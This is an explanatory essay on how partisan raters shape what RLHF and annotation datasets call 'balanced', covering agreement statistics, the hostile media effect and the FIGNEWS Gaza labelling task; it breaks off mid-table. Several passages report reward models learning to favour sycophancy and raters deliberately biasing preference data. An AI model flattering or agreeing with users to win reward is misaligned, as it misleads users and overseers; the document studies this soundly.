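# Who decides what is balanced when the raters are parties to the political conflict

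## How raters' judgments come to define balance

Companies that build AI chatbots train and test them partly on human judgments. People record which of a model's answers they prefer, and the company adjusts the model to write more answers like those. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A rater is a person who labels, scores or compares texts or AI answers. Many researchers use "annotator" or "coder" to mean the same thing.

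A rater's background matters little for a recipe or a piece of code, but it matters for text about a war or a disputed election because the rater may belong to one of the sides. The rater may have fled the country, still live there, or answer to its government. A researcher or a company merges many such ratings into one label or score, "balanced" or "biased", and a model that learns from it applies the raters' standard when it answers users who know nothing about them. The problem predates chatbots and arises wherever people from a conflict judge news reports, social media posts or governments.

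### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

Suppose a northern state and its southern neighbour have fought over a border province, and a user asks a chatbot which of them started the war. The model drafts two answers. One states that northern artillery fired first. The other gives only the two governments' accounts.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the training into three steps. The company first trains a language model to answer questions. It then collects comparisons from raters, who see two draft answers and mark a preference, often on a five- or eight-point scale that runs from "much better" for one draft to "much better" for the other. Developers commonly reduce that mark to a plain choice before training on it, so a slight preference and a strong one can count the same. The chosen answer may also be incorrect, because the rater only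 has to prefer it to the other draft.

The records of these choices are called preference data. The company uses them to train a reward model, a second language model that gives any answer a single score and is fitted to give higher scores to the answers raters would prefer. In the last step of training, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it began. The reward model stands in for the raters throughout this step, including on questions they never saw. People or another model then evaluate the finished chatbot by scoring its answers, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

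Developers now replace many human comparisons with AI feedback, in which a model judges answers by written principles, sometimes called a constitution. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but more biased. He reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Written principles do not fully determine what the reward model learns. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, an open Google model that judged answers by the constitution of Anthropic's Claude. The reward model gave positive weight to sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement with the user, although that constitution discourages it. The researchers then fitted a version in which desirable behaviours could not count against an answer and undesirable ones could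 not count in its favour. They exempted two items about political arguments from this constraint, so the feedback determined whether each counted for or against an answer.

### Where a rater's politics can enter

Politics can first enter through the recruitment of raters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers produce "ground truth" (the labels that a model or a test treats as correct), counts the choice of raters among the decisions that shape the result before labeling begins. It cites evidence that raters flag hate speech more readily when the target is their own racial group. Companies that buy preference data usually leave recruitment to a vendor. Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce the data behind the most popular models, and he lists two unanswered questions about who these people are and how many it takes to represent a population.

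The buyer and vendor then agree on guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases. Their wording can change the ratings. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate news articles for four types of bias on a six-point scale, and gave different raters different definitions of the same bias. The average rating for "linguistic bias" was 3.77 when it was defined as slanted word choice and 2.97 when it was defined as demeaning labels. For political bias, the largest gap between definitions was only 0.19 points. The raters' own political orientation changed the scores by less than 0.10 points in every category.

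That last figure is meaningful evidence against the idea that a rater's politics outweighs everything else, but it has limits. It is an average over articles from left, centre and right outlets, so if liberals saw more bias in conservative articles and conservatives saw more in liberal ones, the two shifts would offset each other. The raters were also ordinary members of an online panel reading domestic news, and few of them are likely to have had a relative under fire.

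The third entry point is the rater's judgment. Lambert asks whether professional raters follow the instructions they receive or their own values, but does not answer the question.

The last step is the aggregation rule, which turns many ratings into one label, score or ranking. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, list the usual rules as a majority vote, an average, or a ruling by an expert. Voting and averaging reduce random error, because raters' errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, but they don't remove a bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about raters under prolonged stress, whose preferences might all move in one direction. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data on any deployed model. The arithmetic still holds for any shared bias, including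 a political one, and adding more raters with the same bias only makes the estimate of that bias more precise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly finds that if raters on the whole favour answers that affirm the user's stance, the learned reward favours agreement.

### Positionality and its look-alikes

Positionality is the way a rater's social and political position shapes what they notice and how they judge it. Arzberger and colleagues count lived experience, cultural norms, social identity and personal history as parts of it, and stress that different parts matter for different texts. A northern rater may read "liberated the province" as a plain description because everyone around him says it that way, while a southern rater questions the word "liberated".

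An experiment in *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) suggests that positionality also depends on the task. The researchers asked 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender for harm. Before rating, 60 of them read a short scenario and discussed it with a chatbot, which turned what they said into a brief first-person account of their experience. The other 44 rated the posts without this step. Those who had discussed their experience rated the posts as more harmful (3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) and agreed with one another less. Participants whom the researchers had picked for direct experience of the topic felt that the posts concerned them more, but their harm ratings did not differ reliably from those of other participants. A rater's stated nationality or religion may therefore be a poor guide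 to how they will rate.

Carelessness can also produce the same odd label. Careless raters disagree with everybody, so a drop in agreement could mean that people stopped paying attention. Inattentive raters would have spent less time on each post and written shorter reasons, but Munir and colleagues found neither. They also concede that some participants may have guessed that the study was looking for harm. Their main evidence against this is the fall in agreement, since people who guess the same purpose should agree more.

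Raters may also disagree because some are less competent than others. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, separates differences in skill, which appear on tasks with a checkable answer such as whether a bill passed, from disagreement that follows partisanship, race or gender. A researcher can measure skill against the known answer and give the better raters more weight. Disagreement that follows identity has no answer key, and clearer instructions will not remove it. Sirotkina treats the boundary between the two as a continuum, and a single rating can contain both.

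Deliberate manipulation is the hardest to detect. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) observes that the people involved in RLHF may bias a model unintentionally, and sometimes do so on purpose. A manipulator who marks down an answer they think is fair leaves the same entry in the data as a sincere partisan who thinks it is unfair. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the ratings: who paid the rater, what instructions came with the payment, and whether the rater answers differently when nobody is watching.

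### Parties to a conflict

A person is a party to a conflict if their group, state or cause gains or loses by how the conflict is described, whatever their own opinions. A northerner who blames his own government for the war is still a party to it. A partisan rater is one who is a party to the conflict the text is about, and may be of any of the first three kinds below.

| Kind of rater | Definition | A borderline example |
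|---|---|---|
| Diaspora rater | A partisan rater who comes from the country or group in conflict and lives abroad | A woman born abroad to southern emigrants, who has never visited but sends money to cousins in the province |
| In-country rater | A partisan rater who lives where the conflict is | A foreign nurse, ten years in the province's main town, with no vote there and a house within range of the guns |
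| State-aligned rater | A rater whom a government that is a party employs, instructs, licenses or vets | A lecturer at a northern public university, on the state payroll, to whom no official has ever mentioned the ratings |
| Third-party rater | A rater with no evident stake in the conflict | A citizen of a distant country whose factories sell shells to the south |

These kinds of rater overlap. An embassy employee can be both a diaspora rater and a state-aligned one, and a lecturer who lives in the war zone is both in-country and state-aligned. Having no stake in the conflict does not make a rater neutral either. Fisher and colleagues point out that what looks neutral from one cultural or ideological position can look biased from another, and a third-party rater who has followed the war only through northern newspapers also has a position.

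### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually defend a set of ratings by showing that the raters agreed. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who call nearly everything "balanced" will match most of the time by luck. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. For two raters the common choice is Cohen's kappa, which *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

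Here Pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Pₑ is the sum, over all labels, of the first rater's frequency for that label times the second's. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

In an example with invented numbers, two northern raters and one southern rater mark each of 100 chatbot answers about the border war as favouring the north, balanced, or favouring the south.

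| Number of answers | First northern rater | Second northern rater | Southern rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | favours north | favours north | favours north |
| 35 | balanced | balanced | favours north |
| 37 | favours south | favours south | balanced |
| 2 | favours north | balanced | favours north |
| 2 | balanced | favours north | favours north |
| 3 | balanced | favours south | favours north |
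| 3 | favours south | balanced | favours north |

The northern raters agree on 18 + 35 + 37 = 90 answers, so Pₒ is 0.90. Each of them used "favours north" 20 times, "balanced" 40 times and "favours south" 40 times, so Pₑ = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36. Kappa is 0.54 / 0.64, or 0.84, which most research teams would consider high agreement.

The southern rater used "favours north" 63 times, "balanced" 37 times and "favours south" never. She agreed with each northern rater on 20 of the hundred answers, and no answer was rated balanced by both sides. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.37 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.274, so kappa is −0.074 / 0.726, or −0.10.

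This form of kappa requires two raters who have both labelled every item, whereas Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing labels. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures, defines alpha as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *K-Alpha Calculator*, a paper on software for computing alpha, explains that it can also account for how far apart two labels are. For the three raters above, alpha is 0.14 if every mismatch counts the same. If the labels are treated as a scale and mismatches are weighted by the square of the distance, alpha rises to 0.48, because the southern rater ranks the answers from most pro-northern to most pro-southern in much the same order as her northern colleagues but disagrees with them about where the middle is.

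A reader who saw only the 0.14 could not have known that, because three careless raters could produce the same value as two camps that each rated consistently. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists the failure to distinguish systematic bias from random error as a weakness of alpha and the kappa family.

### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable if raters agree, and valid if they measure what the researcher meant to measure. The two northern raters are highly reliable, but their agreement score of 0.84 can't establish whether they measured balance or only the distance of each answer from what northerners generally believe. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on labelled data in education research, makes the general point that a team can agree perfectly while sharing a systematic bias. The southern rater's dissent doesn't settle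 whether the northern ratings are valid either, because she may be the one who is wrong.

Low agreement is also ambiguous. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, notes that it can reflect real differences of interpretation as well as poor work, and advises researchers to report evidence of validity with the coefficient, such as a comparison with an outside reference. Munir and colleagues obtained alphas of 0.066 and 0.111, close to chance, but they had written the posts so that people with different backgrounds would read them differently, which made high agreement unlikely. Wessel and colleagues found an alpha of 0.56 for political bias among people who used the same definition, compared with 0.11 for gender bias, so American readers share some notion of a politically slanted article.

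The distinction matters in practice because data vendors and researchers use agreement to decide which raters to keep. A quality check that removes the rater who disagrees most with the others would remove the southern rater. The reported kappa would then be 0.84, and readers could not tell from that figure that one side of the war was no longer represented.

### Four meanings of "balanced"

Even a perfectly mixed group of raters needs a definition of "balanced," and the word has at least four meanings that conflict in hard cases.

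Equal space, which gives each side the same amount of coverage, is the easiest standard of balance to check because anyone can count words. Its known failure is false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. The paper's example is a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thought it fine for others to keep doubting it. Equal space suits questions of opinion but misleads when one side has a fact wrong.

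Equal approval means that people on opposing sides approve of the answer to the same degree, and as highly as possible. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) proposed this standard in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* and tested it with 7,434 Americans on 20 disputed issues. On 60% of the issues, the answer that best met the standard gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence on the trade-offs. Equal space is therefore often a good way to get equal approval, though some participants complained of false even-handedness. The researchers deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as who fired first.

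Fidelity to the evidence means giving each claim the weight the evidence supports, regardless of who dislikes the result. It is the only one of the four that can require an answer to side openly with one party. It also shifts the dispute to how the evidence is assessed, since the parties may distrust whoever assesses it.

An answer matches public opinion when it reflects how views are spread across a population. Researchers have often compared chatbots with opinion surveys, but Stray and colleagues remark that nobody argues that the spread of opinion is itself neutral. Someone also has to pick the population. If the north has four times as many people as the south, a survey of both countries will mostly reflect the northern account.

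Suppose international monitors logged the first shells and traced them to northern guns. An answer that follows the evidence would report the log and what it implies. One that divides space equally would give each government a paragraph. One that seeks equal approval might dwell on the suffering on both sides and mention the log only briefly or not at all. One that follows opinion across the two countries would lean towards the northern denial. All four could be labelled "balanced" in a dataset.

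Developers sometimes write their own definition of balance. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a scoring rubric that requires a truly balanced answer to draw the perspectives together into a meaningful assessment, and penalizes answers that list facts about both sides but avoid any verdict. The two-paragraph answer that did so well with Stray's participants would probably lose marks under this rubric.

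### Keeping the disagreement or merging it

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between groups of raters should stay in the data. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak and a strong form. Under weak perspectivism, researchers gather labels from many raters, may weight some more than others, and still reduce them to one label per item. Under strong perspectivism, they keep every label and use them all to train or test a model. Basile and colleagues also apply the idea outside politics. They note that pathologists grading slides of ovarian cancer have reached a kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of only 0.25.

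In the border-war example, an unweighted majority vote labels 35 answers balanced, but the southern rater thinks all of them favour the north. If one northern rater is replaced with a second southerner who judges as the first does, the vote labels 37 answers balanced, none of which were among the original 35. Sirotkina objects to the single label because it favours whichever group dominates the pool. Weighting the raters can make this worse. A scheme that infers each rater's accuracy from how often she agrees with the rest would give the lone southerner in the original pool the least weight.

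The strong form would record the 35 answers as "balanced" to two raters and "favours north" to one. This preserves the dissent, but the proportions still depend on who was recruited, and two-thirds "balanced" reflects only the fact that two of the three raters were northerners. To avoid this, researchers have to record who each rater is and keep the results separate for each side, so they must already know what the sides are. Sirotkina warns, however, that on factual questions, keeping every label may preserve plain error as if it were a point of view. That risk applies to reports of a war, which mix fact and evaluation, often in the same sentence.

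## The Beirut massacre study: both sides see the same news as hostile

In September 1982 the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, and Christian militiamen then massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. American television networks covered the killings and the question of Israel's responsibility for them. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), the Stanford psychologists Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed the same broadcasts to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students, who were in much the same position as the invented raters of the border war. Each group thought the coverage favoured the other side. People with a strong stake in an issue tend to see even-handed coverage of it as biased against them, which researchers now call the hostile media effect.

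### The experiment

The researchers had first looked for the effect in the 1980 presidential election. Of the 160 voters they telephoned, 66% thought the media had been fair, but 89% of those who saw favouritism said it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Carter and Reagan to rate particular articles, and the pattern disappeared. Few of these people still cared about the campaign, so the researchers looked for an issue with fiercer partisans.

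The participants in the Beirut study were 144 Stanford students, some of them recruited through pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations. Sixty-eight described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. The partisan groups already disagreed about the event. On average, pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and pro-Arab students assigned it 57%. The students watched six news segments from ABC, CBS and NBC, 36 minutes in all, then filled in a questionnaire. The table gives their average answers.

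| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Standards applied to Israel compared with other countries (1 = higher, 7 = lower) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Focus on Israel's role (1 = too much, 9 = not enough) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
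| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The students estimated the shares of references themselves after watching, and nobody checked their estimates against a transcript. The last row shows that each side expected the broadcasts to turn undecided viewers against it. *Hostile Media Perceptions* (Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther, 2002) describes a follow-up in which another researcher, Perloff, showed such footage to nonpartisan students. The footage did not change their attitudes toward Israel or the Palestine Liberation Organization.

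The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every measure, but Vallone and colleagues advise against concluding that the pro-Israeli students were right about the coverage. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned further towards it than they realised. The better-informed neutrals also gave ratings about midway between the two sides. The researchers left it to others to measure the coverage's slant independently, so the study shows that the two sides cannot both be right, but not which is wrong.

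### Different standards and different perceptions

Vallone and colleagues separate two explanations. The first is that partisans apply different standards to the same content. If a broadcast assigns Israel half the blame, a viewer who thinks Israel bore a fifth of it will find the broadcast too harsh, and a viewer who thinks Israel bore most of it will find the broadcast lenient, even if both describe it in the same words. The second is that partisans perceive or remember different content. Their estimates of favourable references, 16% against 42%, suggest this. So do their predictions about neutral viewers, since a partisan would presumably prefer to believe that an open-minded stranger would come round to his view.

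To see whether perception fully explained the gap in bias ratings, the researchers compared the two sides' ratings while controlling for how favourable each student thought the content was. A large gap remained, and they concluded that both mechanisms were at work. The test's weakness is that students rated content and bias on the same questionnaire. A student who was angry about the broadcasts may have lowered his estimate of favourable references to match.

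A later experiment, reported in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media* (Litovsky, 2021), suggests that this can happen. Litovsky gave 102 Americans a *New York Times* article about a knife attack on Israelis. One group first rated specific features, such as the headline, wording and omissions, with the article in front of them. The other group first rated the article's overall bias from memory. On a scale from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more bias, the specific features averaged 3.13 and the overall judgment 4.56. When the second group then rated the specific features, they found more bias in them (3.90) than the first group had, although they could now reread the article. Litovsky changed both the type of question and access to the article, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Only 37 participants took a side, and most of those cared little about the conflict. Still,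 the results are a reason to have raters assess specific features before they judge the whole article.

Rereading would help more if partisans forget what favours their side than if they remember a passage but classify it as hostile. Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart (2004) list selective recall as one of three proposed explanations of the effect. Litovsky describes the other two as different standards and selective categorisation, and reports that research on genetically modified food favoured categorisation over recall. That result is worse for AI companies, because their raters have to classify an answer but usually don't have to remember it, since it is on the screen.

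### Better-informed partisans saw more bias

Within each side, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. The correlation was 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab ones. Vallone and colleagues suggest that people who know more can think of more that a fair broadcast should have included. Emotional involvement could also explain the pattern, because it was closely correlated with knowledge (0.74), although knowledge predicted perceived bias better. The researchers also tested knowledge with a 16-item quiz. Quiz scores showed the same pattern more weakly, but the researchers set them aside because factual disputes made the quiz hard to score.

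This complicates the common practice of hiring raters for their expertise. A company that wants to know whether an answer about the border war leaves out an important ceasefire needs raters who followed the war closely. If the Beirut pattern holds, well-informed northerners and southerners will disagree more than less informed ones, and experts from one side will be further from the opposing view than ordinary citizens from the same side. Weighting raters by a knowledge test may not solve this, since the abandoned quiz suggests that the parties to a live conflict will dispute the answer key. Knowledge looks like a safer criterion for third-party raters, because the better-informed neutrals stood between the two sides, but the study included only 49 neutral students.

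### How large the effect is, and when it fades

Christen and colleagues found the effect in the 1997 strike by the Teamsters union against the parcel company UPS. They wrote a news article that gave both sides about equal coverage and sent it to UPS managers, union members and students. On a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 means no bias, the managers thought the article favoured the Teamsters by 1.2 points and the Teamsters thought it favoured UPS by 1.1. Neutral students' ratings did not differ reliably from 0. Students who sympathised with one side but didn't belong to it were slightly inclined to think the article favoured that side, though this could have been chance.

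Christen and colleagues infer that belonging to an organisation in the dispute produces the effect more reliably than having an opinion about it. A person's stake in a conflict may therefore be a better predictor of the effect than their answers to an attitude survey.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give similar estimates of the effect's size. Hansen and Kim (2011) analysed 34 studies and found an average correlation of 0.296, according to *The Hostile Media Effect*, a master's thesis by Krismer (2020). Krismer criticises their statistics and their inclusion of surveys that asked about news coverage in general. His own analysis covered 23 studies, all of them experiments that showed the same material to two opposing groups. The average gap between the groups was 0.67 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93. Hansen and Kim's correlation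 converts to about 0.62 on the same scale.

Suppose a random northern reader and a random southern reader each rate how far a text favours the north. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.67 standard deviations between the two groups' averages means the southerner gives the higher rating about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The gap in the Beirut study was 2.24, the largest in Krismer's set, which corresponds to 94%. Later studies tended to find smaller effects, but the Beirut study is the only one in the set from before 2001 and may account for much of that trend. Its result is a better guide to committed partisans in a bitter conflict than to partisans in general.

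When a text clearly favours one side, both sides may agree on which way it leans and disagree only about how far. Researchers call this the relative hostile media effect. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers. Krismer found an average gap of 0.35 where both groups put the slant on the same side of the scale and 0.83 where they put it on opposite sides. The difference was not statistically significant, and it may partly reflect how he sorted the studies, because two groups on opposite sides of a midpoint will usually be further apart.

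The supposed source of a text also affects whether partisans see it as hostile. In an experiment reported by UW–Madison's agriculture college (CALS), Gunther and Schmitt gave identical text about genetically modified food to biotechnology researchers and to members of a food cooperative that opposed it. Each group thought the text was slanted against its side when it appeared to come from a national newspaper. The effect disappeared, and on some measures reversed, when Gunther and Schmitt presented the text as a student's essay. In Krismer's figures, the gap falls from 0.81 to 0.12. Litovsky reports that in a follow-up, either a small audience or a student author was enough to remove the effect. Partisans therefore seem to worry about how a text will affect other readers, and raters who know that millions of people use a chatbot have reason to worry about the same thing.

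An AI byline can also soften the reaction. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,197 Americans, who all read the same article on gun regulation with three arguments for it and three against. Readers who believed an AI had written the article saw less hostility in it than readers who believed a journalist had, by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. People who already liked AI showed no such difference. Only the byline varied, so the experiments tested attitudes to AI authorship and not the qualities of AI-written text. They took place in autumn 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so readers may trust an AI byline more or less today.

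### "Both sides complain, so it must be balanced"

In 1980 *Time* magazine printed two letters about the same profile of Ronald Reagan. One reader called it "a slick hatchet job", and the other asked why the magazine hadn't simply endorsed him. An editor who read both letters might feel that the article was roughly balanced.

A news report can be slanted even when both sides complain about it. One report on the border war spends eight paragraphs on northern officials' account and mentions only in the last line that monitors traced the first shells to northern guns. It is slanted towards the north. Northern readers still complain that it repeats the accusation at all, and southern readers complain more strongly that it buries the most important fact.

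A simple model makes the argument precise. Let *s* be the real slant of a text on a scale like the one in the Beirut study, where 1 is strongly against the north, 5 is fair and 9 is strongly in favour of the north. Northern readers rate every text *a* points too low and southern readers rate every text *b* points too high:

northern rating = s − a

southern rating = s + b

Northern readers complain when their rating is below 5, and southern readers when theirs is above 5. Both sides therefore complain whenever *s* lies between 5 − b and 5 + a. If *a* and *b* are both 2, this range runs from 3 to 7, which is half of the scale.

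| Text | Real slant | Northern rating | Southern rating | Who complains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed report | 5 | 3 | 7 | Both, equally |
| Report that buries the monitors' finding | 6 | 4 | 8 | Both, the south more |
| Report that omits the finding | 7 | 5 | 9 | The south only |

Complaints from both sides do rule out a slant strong enough to satisfy the side it favours. But the more sensitive partisans are, the stronger a slant can be without satisfying them, so these complaints are the weakest evidence of balance in the most bitter conflicts. Letters and public protests are even weaker evidence, because satisfied partisans seldom write in and, as Vallone and colleagues point out, some people complain to put pressure on the media.

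Comparing the strength of the two sides' complaints does not reliably show which way a text is slanted, because one side may be more sensitive than the other. In the second row, the southern rating is three points from fair and the northern rating only one, and the text does favor the north. But an even-handed text would get the same ratings of 4 and 8 if southern readers were more sensitive than northern ones, with *a* at 1 and *b* at 3. The Beirut study has the same problem. The average of the two partisan ratings, 2.9 and 6.7, is 4.8, almost exactly fair, but that average measures the coverage only if both sides were equally sensitive. If the neutral students' 3.8 is correct, the coverage was slanted against Israel, and the pro-Arab students were off by 2.9 points and the pro-Israeli students by 0.9.

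### What partisan ratings can still reveal

The partisan ratings are still useful. When the same readers rate both the even-handed report and the one that buries the finding, the northern rating rises from 3 to 4 and the southern rating from 7 to 8. Both sides register the one-point shift towards the north, and a researcher can detect it without knowing *a* or *b*. If she also has one text whose slant is already known, she can work out *a* and *b* from its ratings and correct the ratings of other texts.

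This works only if partisans respond to what a text contains, and experiments with rewritten headlines suggest that they do. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had an AI model revise opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. Replacing emotive words with milder ones didn't change the ratings of 179 Republican readers. In a second experiment, the model reframed the issue itself, and conservatives found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete, while liberals did not turn against them. Partisan ratings can therefore detect a change in framing but may miss a change in wording. Six OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, also simulated the readers, but they would have been poor substitutes for real partisans. The models wrongly predicted a clear effect from the milder words, and three also predicted a liberal backlash to the reframing that didn't occur.

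Correcting the ratings also requires *a* and *b* to stay the same across texts. The experiments with student essays and AI bylines show that *a* and *b* can change depending on who raters think wrote the text, so raters should see every text with the same label or with no label.

The reasons people give for a complaint can also help show whether it is valid. Mayer (2019), in *Your Survey is Biased*, asked 300 local officials in Colorado and Utah whether his survey on energy and economic development was biased, and more than a third said it definitely or probably was. Of the 68 who explained why, 17% complained of political bias, for example that leftists run the universities, and 7% thought the survey favoured fossil fuels. But 40% objected that the answer options were too narrow or left no room to explain, which are faults a researcher can check and fix. Similarly, if a southern rater writes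 that an answer omits the monitors' finding, the developer can check whether it does, whatever the rater's sympathies.

Preference data usually records only which answer the rater chose. In the model, northern readers rate a text 5, or "fair", when its real slant is 7. They would still correctly identify which of two answers leans further north, because their error is the same for both. But if asked which is fairer, they would choose an answer with a real slant of 7 over one with a real slant of 5, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to score the report that leaves out the monitors higher.

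## Labelling the Gaza war and Facebook's Arabic removals

The raters of the border war are invented. In 2024, 85 real people labelled Facebook posts about the war in Gaza as unbiased or as biased against one side or the other. They worked in sixteen teams, and each team wrote its own instructions. They were taking part in FIGNEWS ("Framing the Israel War on Gaza News"), a shared task, which is a research competition where every team works on the same data. Three years earlier, during a shorter round of fighting, Arab users had accused Facebook of deleting posts that supported the Palestinians, and researchers asked 106 Arab raters whether such posts had broken Facebook's rules.

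### Sixteen teams with sixteen sets of guidelines

*The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' overview of the competition, describes its design. The organisers collected public posts that contained the word "Gaza" and that verified accounts had published between 7 October 2023 and 31 January 2024. They kept 15,000 posts with many likes, shares and comments from ten key moments of the war, 3,000 each in Arabic, English, French, Hebrew and Hindi, and divided them into 15 batches. Raters saw the text, its original language and machine translations into English and Arabic, but not who had published the post or when.

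The teams had seven labels to choose from: unbiased, biased against Palestine, biased against Israel, biased against both, biased against others, unclear, and not applicable. The organisers supplied one example of each and left the definitions to the teams. To qualify, a team had to label the first two batches. Its members could divide 1,800 of these posts among themselves, but several members had to label the other 200 independently so that the organisers could measure agreement.

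The 85 raters gave details about themselves voluntarily. Forty-three were native speakers of Arabic and 21 of Urdu. None named Hebrew, though one declined to answer. Twenty-four came from South Asia, 19 from the Levant, 16 from North Africa and 11 from Western Europe. Most were women, more than half were under 25, and 51 had a background in engineering or technology. The form did not ask about nationality, religion or ties to the conflict, so it is unknown how many raters were parties to it. The organisers acknowledge that some groups were heavily overrepresented and that people may have joined because of views they already held. Because Israelis were apparently absent, the competition could not repeat the Beirut study's comparison of two opposed camps, and it is more useful as evidence about the effects of guidelines.

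### Agreement inside teams and between them

Average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.445 between members of the same team and 0.219 between members of different teams, a gap of 22.6 points on the organisers' hundred-point scale. The two figures come from different posts, but the organisers drew both sets at random from the same batches, so differences between the posts are unlikely to explain the gap.

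| Team | Raters | Kappa within the team | Kappa with other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPColab | 21 | 0.788 | 0.277 |
| JusticeLeague | 3 | 0.644 | 0.199 |
| Sina | 10 | 0.614 | 0.118 |
| Groningen Annotates Gaza | 7 | 0.435 | 0.253 |
| Bias Bluff Busters | 4 | 0.433 | 0.144 |
| The Lexicon Ladies | 3 | 0.372 | 0.291 |
| Average of all sixteen | 5.3 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

Agreement within a team was a poor predictor of its agreement with other teams. Across the sixteen teams, the correlation between the last two columns is 0.23. It drops to about −0.10 without SQUad, a pair of raters who agreed with the other teams no more often than chance.

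The team with the highest internal agreement was also one of the most homogeneous. In *NLPColab at FigNews 2024 Shared Task*, Abdul Rauf, Sarfraz and colleagues (2024) report that all their raters were women studying computer science in Pakistan whose native language was Urdu. The raters read machine translations of every post that wasn't in English. They also trained together, met regularly and reviewed one another's labels, so nobody can tell how much of their agreement came from similar backgrounds and how much from training.

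Another team's paper, *Bias Bluff Busters at FIGNEWS 2024 Shared Task* (Pareti, Heierli and colleagues, 2024), recommends testing guidelines on a diverse pool of raters, because a uniform group may agree whatever the guidelines contain. The competition's scoring worked against this advice, since a team could raise its guidelines score by recruiting people who already thought alike. Half of that score came from an eight-point checklist and the other half from the agreement among the team's own raters, measured by kappa. NLPColab won with seven points out of eight, while BiasGanda had all eight but came sixth because its raters' kappa was only 0.31.

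The Sina team's raters were ten native Arabic speakers studying for master's degrees in law at Birzeit University, in the West Bank. They are the clearest case of in-country raters in the competition. *Sina at FigNews 2024* (Duaibes, Jaber and colleagues, 2024) reports an average kappa of 0.808, but the twenty values it lists for pairs of students average about 0.63, close to the organisers' figure of 0.614. The higher figure seems to belong to a different measure of agreement. The pairs' values ranged from −0.11, slightly worse than chance, to a perfect 1. An expert reviewed the students' first two batches, and at the end each pair met to discuss their disagreements and changed labels where they could agree. If the team calculated its kappa after those meetings, some of the agreement came from the meetings.

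### Opposite results on the same posts

Bias Bluff Busters, a team of four linguists and language technologists living in Western Europe, found four times as many posts biased against Israel as against Palestine. A team based mainly at the University of Groningen found more posts biased against Palestine than against Israel, by a wider margin. In *GroningenAnnotatesGaza at the FIGNEWS 2024 Shared Task*, Al Khatib, Gemelli and colleagues (2024) describe the team's seven raters as specialists in linguistics, computational linguistics and Middle Eastern studies, with Italian, Dutch, Arabic and Bengali among their native languages.

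| Team | Posts | Against Palestine | Against Israel | Against others | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
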